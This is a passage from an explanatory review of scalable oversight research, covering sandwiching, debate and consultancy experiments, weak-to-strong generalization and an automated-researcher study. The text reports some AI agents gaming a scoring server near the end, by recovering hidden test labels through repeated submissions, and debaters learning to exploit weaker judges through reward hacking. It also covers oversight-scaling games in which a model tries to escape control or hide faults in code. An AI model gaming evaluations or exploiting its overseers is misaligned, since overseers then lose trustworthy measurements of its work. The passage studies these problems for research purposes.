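People can still oversee some tasks that have low ratings. Inventing an optimization method is very hard to split, but anyone with a computer can test the finished method by training networks with it. Oversight is hardest when a task resists splitting and its result can't be tested safely, as with assessing an advanced AI system.

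| Task | Can workers manage with little context? | Can someone name the subquestions in advance? | Can the overseer judge the parts? | Can someone combine the answers reliably? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing powers of a permutation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Finding a fact through a chain of searches | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | An early mistake misdirects later searches |
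| Summarizing a novel | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some themes build up through many small hints |
| Debugging a large program | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | A fix in one place can cause a fault elsewhere |
| Comparing two transit designs | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Estimates share forecasts, and the final choice involves values |
| Detecting deception by an AI assistant | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | The evidence may lie in the conversation as a whole |
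| Inventing a new optimization method | No | No | Partly | Partly | The subquestions depend on a concept nobody has yet |
| Assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe | Partly | Partly | No | No | The parts need contested judgements, and the evidence is correlated |

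## Why are oversight experiments run on questions with known answers, and what do they show?

The ratings in that table are judgements because nobody has measured most of them. To measure how well an oversight method works, a researcher has to compare the overseer's verdicts with the right answers. A program can compute the right answers for powers of a permutation, but nobody has them for the safety of an advanced AI system. Where right answers are plentiful, a developer could usually train the system on them and wouldn't need the method.

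The difficulty continues once a system is in use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of how to respond when a system trained with an oversight method seems to be misbehaving. The training may have failed, or the system may be right for reasons its overseer can't follow.

Asking experts to grade the results helps only if the experts are reliable. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, even an expert would find it very hard to directly judge an AI agent's full output on an open-ended task such as a data analysis. Experts may also share the overseer's blind spots.

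### Testing people who know less than the model

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around the problem. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model knows more than the test overseers but less than the experts. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the overseers are satisfied, the experts examine the result.

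Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with debunked studies and uninformed posts. People without medical training would try to make the model give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Clinicians would then grade the advice, and if the method had failed, the group would try another. The eventual goal is a method that works the first time, so that nobody needs the clinicians' grades.

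*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstration, with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, but they could ask an Anthropic chat assistant about it.

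| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and 18 to 28 points higher than people alone. These results come from only four people per task, each answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task but left out one who knew too much to represent a weak overseer, having scored 84% alone on one task and 89% on the other. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't,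 and this let them learn when to trust the model.

Even so, combined votes at the scale's maximum confidence were wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% of the time on the stories. Participants also found the model more useful for facts than for interpretation. When they asked about a story's message, for example, it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

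Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model is right on 65% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. If the person follows that strategy, answering what they know and copying the model otherwise, they score 79% without evaluating anything the model told them. This advantage over the model alone shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

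### What a testable question leaves out

Experiments on debate and assisted judging share several design features that let researchers score them. Each feature also removes a difficulty that a real overseer would face.

| Design feature | Why experimenters use it | What it removes from real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | They can score a verdict automatically and know how well guessing would do | Noticing that every option is wrong, or that someone has asked the wrong question |
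| One correct answer | An answer key can settle the matter | Contested judgements, conflicts between values, and answers that are partly right |
| Passages hidden from the judge | They can make the judge less informed than the debaters | Differences in skill or understanding that would remain if the judge could see everything |
| Balanced labels, with half the arguments or answers wrong | Always agreeing earns no advantage, and there are enough errors to study | The temptation to trust a system that is usually right, and the search for rare errors |
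| Short exchanges | Paid participants can finish a session | Errors spread across a long document or a large program, and the tiredness of reading it |
| Models not trained to persuade the judge | They can use existing models cheaply | Arguments that training has shaped to exploit the judge's weaknesses |

Balanced labels can make a judge's rejections seem more reliable than they would be if false answers were rare. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of true answers and 80% of false ones. If half the answers are false, 80% of the judge's rejections are correct. But if only 50 of 1,000 answers are false, the judge rejects 40 false answers and 190 true ones, so about five in six rejections are mistakes. The judge could raise their accuracy from 80% to 95% by accepting every answer, but would then catch no errors.

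### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Early debate experiments made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding a text from it. The debaters could read and quote from a QuALITY story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Parrish and colleagues tried this in 2022 with people as both debaters and judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

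*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. In each round the debaters could quote up to 1.8% of the story on average, and the judge decided when to end the debate. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer chosen at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the expert but hears from no opponent.

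Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, debate will improve and consultancy will get worse. But they found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. They added the consultancy condition only partway through data collection, so they did not fully control the comparison.

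Later experiments with AI debaters did find a difference between debate and consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo was the debater and consultant, and the judges again could not read the story. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two options. Language model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed much of the gap between model judges with and without the story.

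Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguments. They generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had a model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about these stories.

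The stories were favourable material for that test. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. A program marked which quotations appeared in the text, and judges learned to trust only those. In a debate over a transit plan, by contrast, both sides could quote the budget accurately and still disagree about whether the forecasts behind it were sound.

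### When the judge can see all the evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They compared it with consultancy and with letting the judge answer directly, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and four language models of varying strength served as judges.

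Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It clearly beat direct answering only on the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. All the judges did better still when they could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did better answering alone on these tasks, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters.

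Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge missing information rather than helping the judge evaluate it. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline, because it forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose, it picked the correct answer on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, but judges found it just as convincing when it had chosen wrongly. Debate helped most in those cases, but it somewhat reduced accuracy when the first debater had chosen correctly.

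*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) changed the protocol and found a larger benefit on tasks with no hidden information. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model decides whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a view it rejects. A weaker model then judges the solution. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the main baseline was the same proposer defending its own solution without a critic.

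In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong ones. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it.

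One good critique was enough, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They haven't tested it on fuzzier tasks. A critic of a program can give the judge an input to work through that makes the program fail, but a critic of a safety assessment may have nothing comparable to offer.

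### Overseers who know the model is usually right

Outside experiments, an overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy, not debate. Unlike in experimental consultancy, however, the model picks its own answer and is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues recreated that situation with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then talked to an OpenAI chat model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

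Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. On the 192 questions where the model was originally wrong, participants answered 72 correctly (38%), which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant exposed a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies.

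Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, which resembles a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, however, it did help on the questions where the model was wrong, which is where an overseer most needs help. If the model had been right 95% of the time, an improvement on its errors would have barely changed overall accuracy.

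Looking things up didn't solve the problem either. In a second study, participants researched long GPT-4 answers online, and some also received advice from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the advice gave no overall advantage.

People may have particular trouble recognizing a false argument on subjects they know little about. In the conversations analysed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the person started with low confidence. They were less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods to people who were already confident of the truth. But only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so few people started out confident of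 the truth. These people heard only one side, so the results don't show how an opponent would have affected their answers.

### Controversial claims and specialist topics

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions on which judges already had strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, either debated the claims or acted as a consultant assigned to one side.

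Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics. Consultancy did the most harm to people who began with the right answer and whose consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

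Rahman and colleagues also tried model judges. GPT-4o reached 78.5% with debate when its instructions described a particular person's background and beliefs and the debaters could see that description. Human judges reached 70.1%. The claims were controversial among the public, but experts had checked each one against scientific articles, so each still had a clear correct answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on specialist topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each question in three turns of up to 100 words. Online participants judged the debates, and roughly half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

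Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and guessing would give 46 on average. The debates therefore corrected many wrong beliefs, but it isn't clear that they left people more accurate than chance. With groups this small, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be luck too.

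Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not make people more accurate.

Model judges gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions, so they were poor substitutes for an overseer who can't.

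Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven model judges discuss the debates, after instructing some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. A panel of identical judges may therefore protect less against error than its size suggests.

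### A widening gap, and debaters trained to win

Several of these experiments compared judges of different strengths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system widens. Language models played an overseer and an opponent in four games: a social deduction game, a debate, a search for hidden faults in code, and a role-played attempt to keep an AI system under control.

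They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict results. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating in the game itself, and about 9% of the time if it is rated 400 points lower. But a model can have a high general rating and still be poor at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each role.

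They then calculated the success rate for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the risk of failure grows with each step, as it does in decomposition. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the modelled success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the role-play. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

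Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters' success at misleading them hardly changed. But on one of the four sets of questions, the judges barely improved either. The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The model also assumes that debaters oppose each other, although more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The success rates are extrapolated from games between existing models, not observed when controlling more capable ones.

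Most of these experiments also prompted existing models to argue, whereas debate as an oversight method trains them to win. Carro and colleagues report early results from training. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that debate can reduce such exploitation compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback.

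In one version of that training setup, the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a math problem was correct. It was instructed to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have made the theorem up. A judge can apply that rule in mathematics because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. A judge who applied a similar rule to transit plans would have to reject them all, because every plan relies on unproven forecasts.

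## What did the weak-to-strong experiments test?

Debate is meant to improve the overseer's verdicts, but Burns and colleagues left the verdicts flawed and measured how far a capable model could surpass them. They used a small language model as the supervisor, which kept the experiments fast and let them choose how weak the supervisor was.

### Three models and one ratio

Each experiment compares three models on the same task. All three start as pretrained models, which have been trained only to predict a large body of text. The researchers then train each one further on the task, which is called finetuning.

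1. The weak supervisor is a small model that they finetune on half of the training data, using correct labels. It then labels the other half and gets some of it wrong.
2. The strong student is a large model that they finetune on those flawed labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, finetuned on correct labels. It shows how well the large model does when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

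All three then take a test with known answers. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 79% has a PGR of 0.5. Moving the student's score by one point would change the PGR to 0 or 1, whereas in the first example it would change the PGR by only 0.05. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score near 80% by about 1.3 points, so a PGR from the second example would be almost meaningless.

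PGR also doesn't show how many mistakes remain. The student that recovered 60% of the gap still gets 28% of the questions wrong. Because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor, it can be positive even when the supervision made the model worse. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without finetuning.

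### Strong results on quizzes, weak ones on human preferences

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of ten million. The results below are for these models, on test questions much like the training ones. Later experiments have tried production models and data that differs from the training data.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which they made from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, with roughly equal numbers of each answer. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They took these comparisons from data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which score replies so that an assistant can learn to produce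 better ones.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student | Most successful fix | PGR with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for larger students |
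| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement | Generative finetuning | About 10 to 20 points higher |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, although they were not trained to. Their gains varied widely. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The 25% in the table is the median for the smallest supervisor.

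Reward modelling, the task closest to real oversight, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they leave open why reward modelling did so much worse than the language questions. The PGR for reward modelling is also limited as evidence. The "correct" labels are people's preferences, so even the ceiling reflects only agreement with human raters. And the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train an assistant to maximize its scores, which is when a reward model tends to fail as a substitute for the real goal.

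### Three ways to raise the gain

The confidence loss lets the student partly trust its own answer. In plain finetuning, the student adjusts towards the probability that the supervisor gives. With the confidence loss, it adjusts towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that a statement is true, while the student rates it more likely true than false. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training on this target makes the student more confident in its own answer, even though the supervisor disagrees. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree; otherwise it reinforces the student's mistakes. On the language questions, the method made small students slightly worse and greatly improved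 large ones with weak supervisors.

The method also depends on the datasets, which the researchers built with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". Related methods did badly when one answer was much more common. An overseer looking for dangerous code would face that imbalance, probably without knowing how rare the dangerous cases are.

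Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one still, and the process repeats. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the largest student. On chess puzzles, where PGR had been high for small gaps between supervisor and student and low for large ones, bootstrapping kept accuracy rising with the student's size. Early experiments found only small improvements on language questions and none on reward modelling, where PGR had not been higher for small gaps.

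Generative finetuning trains the student on the task's text before training it on any labels. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, including those that people had ranked worst. This training included no information about which replies people preferred, but it raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same finetuning.

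When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best moment to stop training, which raised PGR by about 15 points on language questions and 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. They call this "cheating" because a real overseer would not have the correct answers. They also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets out of that process.

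EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It used the same language datasets and a few additions, 25 in all. On four of them, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to measure. Llama 3 8B outperformed its supervisor on the other 21.

Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistently improving on plain finetuning. It did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant, apparently because it tended to lose by larger margins than it won by. This is consistent with the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at roughly these model sizes.

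EleutherAI's other changes had no consistent benefit. One used the student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Another trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activity and dropped the labels that differed most from the classifier's predictions. EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. It also argues that, because results differed so much between datasets, a developer would need a signal more reliable than the supervisor to check whether a model had generalized as hoped.

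### What pretraining contributes

Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, plain finetuning should teach the student to copy the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, giving a PGR of zero. For PGR to be above zero, something has to make the correct answers easier to learn than the supervisor's answers.

The models most likely learned the skills during pretraining. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave models five solved examples in the prompt instead of finetuning them. The largest models then did about as well as finetuned ones on many of these tasks. If they already had the skills from pretraining, the examples only had to show them which skill to use.

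In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how weak-to-strong generalization changes over the course of pretraining. They took 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from the start of pretraining to the end. They trained each version on labels from a smaller model of the same family, for tasks about whether a chatbot's reply was helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to outperform the smaller model. Later versions did increasingly well until their accuracy levelled off and only fluctuated.

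The same paper proves a version of this result for a simplified model, in which the task is to find one correct direction in d-dimensional space. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For the hard tasks that the proof covers, training noise overwhelms this weak signal, and the student fails even with correct labels. Pretraining can put the student close enough to the correct direction that each training step moves it closer on average, despite the supervisor's bias. The error then falls until the bias prevents further progress.

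Yao and colleagues model all of pretraining as a single statistical step that finds the direction along which the data vary most. They acknowledge that other theorists have derived weak-to-strong gains without pretraining, under particular assumptions, but claim that the gains are reliable in language models because of pretraining.

A version's gains also closely tracked how well a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from that version's internal activity. Some of that correlation is expected, because the student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model.

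### Errors that are hard to copy

A student can improve on its supervisor only if it fails to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that this happens when copying the mistakes would force the student to make additional errors. In the paper's example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

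The rule would wrongly label "an incredible waste of an evening" as positive. A student that looks only at individual words can reproduce this by giving weight only to the two words the rule uses. It is then exactly as accurate as the rule, and useless on reviews that contain neither word. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences puts this review close to "a horrible waste of an evening", which the rule labels correctly. It can't easily label one positive and the other negative, so copying the mistake would mean getting similar reviews wrong too. Lang and colleagues found that a student of this kind improved on the rule's labels and did reasonably well on reviews the rule didn't cover.

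The kind of error can therefore matter as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues tested this with a set of science questions. They restricted the supervisor to part of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and the student barely improved on the supervisor. When they instead introduced the same number of errors at random, the student had no pattern to learn and scored well above the accuracy of its labels.

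In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, even though the larger ones had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Small models' errors seem hard for large models to reproduce, at least with limited training data.

According to the theory in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), a student repeats a supervisor's error on new examples only to the extent that the student's principal representations can express that error. These representations are the main patterns the student extracts from the data.

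In their toy example, the task is to predict a number y, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The supervisor receives y mixed with noise, and its best prediction is 0.6y plus noise with a variance of 0.24. Because it shrinks every answer by 40% and adds noise, its mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student receives y without noise and has no main pattern that matches the supervisor's noise. It learns to predict 0.6y, which removes the noise but keeps all of the shrinkage, so its mean squared error is 0.4², or 0.16.

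In this example, the student fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. It memorizes the noise using incidental details of the training examples, which don't recur in new ones. So a student can closely match its supervisor during training and still outperform it on new examples.

Xue and colleagues used the theory to measure how much the student's main patterns can express that the supervisor's can't. The measure requires no correct labels, and it correlated strongly with the student's error in tests with 52 language models on five language tasks. A developer might use it to choose among supervisors, but not to determine how accurate the student is.

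### What the supervisor adds

In Burns and colleagues' explanation, the supervisor draws out knowledge the student already has. The supervisor can also have knowledge the student lacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 of the same language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters, and the students had seven to nine billion.

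| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Estimated maximum if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisor started out more accurate than the student because it had already trained on correct labels for the task. On these averages, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 46%.

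Goel and colleagues then looked at questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. When only the ceiling model was right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, so it had drawn on its own knowledge. When only the supervisor was right, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, although chance differences between training runs could also explain some of it. Either way, the usual ceiling is not a true upper limit, and a student's PGR could in principle exceed 1.

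If supervisors contribute knowledge of their own, students should gain more from supervisors that are unlike them. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Students improved more on their own starting accuracy when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The accuracy gap between the two models explained much of this, and after controlling for it the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. This doesn't show that dissimilarity causes the gain, because nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

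The same study compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If dissimilarity does cause part of the gain, models may have less to learn from each other as they improve.

### Would a person's errors be as easy to ignore?

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and a person supervising a superhuman model. They call the first imitation saliency. Pretraining on human text teaches a large model how people think and what they get wrong, but not which mistakes a small model makes. A superhuman model might therefore easily predict what its human supervisor would say, and give that answer even when it could produce a more accurate one.

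This difference probably inflates the measured gain. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain finetuning, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss, though some tasks still showed a real gain. No model can predict a human reviewer that perfectly, so the effect in practice should lie in between.

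Human supervisors could also produce larger gains than these experiments suggest. The supervisors and students in the GPT-4 family shared an architecture and training data, whereas a person and a language model learn in very different ways. If Goel and colleagues are right that students gain more from dissimilar supervisors, a person may add more than a small model does. People also make inconsistent errors, which a student can average out. The balance of these effects depends on how much human error is systematic, which experiments with model supervisors can't measure.

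The second difference is pretraining leakage. The pretraining text almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in the test, with answers written by people, so the supervisor's labels only had to draw out a skill that people had already demonstrated in that text. No such text exists for abilities that people lack. A superhuman model would have to develop such abilities in other ways, such as by trial and error, and they might be harder to draw out with weak labels.

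Leakage probably inflates the gain as well, but it can't explain all of it. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two student models that had been pretrained on images without any labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 58% and 42%. Still, people easily sort photographs by the object they show, and objects of the same kind tend to look alike, so the right categories may have been unusually easy for the students to find.

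Leakage could occasionally lower PGR. A small supervisor may have seen the same material as the student, which raises the supervisor's score toward the ceiling. The gap between them is then so narrow that a point or two of chance variation can move PGR substantially in either direction.

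## Do weak-to-strong gains survive a change of data, model or scale?

Burns and colleagues mostly tested their student models on questions much like the training ones, using models from a single family. Anyone who applies weak supervision to real work will have to change the data, the model or the kind of task. The new data might be scans from a different hospital, and a new model would probably be much larger. A developer might also use a method designed for comparing chat replies to check computer programs. A method can still work after one of these changes but fail after another.

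In the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues took methods that AI agents had developed on one benchmark and tried them under changes of data, model and scale.

### Nine agents and one benchmark

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

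The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

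The agents didn't have the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. A real overseer would have no such server. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Choosing the run with the best score can inflate a result through luck alone. Suppose a method's test accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The best of 100 runs will then be about 3.3 points above the method's average. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, that adds about 0.16 to the PGR.

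Some agents did exploit the scores. They trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. For the five test questions they were least sure about, agents also worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR went up or down. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

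The 0.97 was measured partly on new data, since the training pairs came from two collections of human preferences and part of the test came from two others. But the agents had selected their methods using scores on that same test, so the result can't show how the methods would do on data that played no part in the selection.

### From chat replies to mathematics and code

For a stricter test, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to tasks the agents had not used in their search. One task was to judge whether a mathematics solution was correct, and the other whether a program was correct. The researchers could adjust each method's settings but could not add or remove components.

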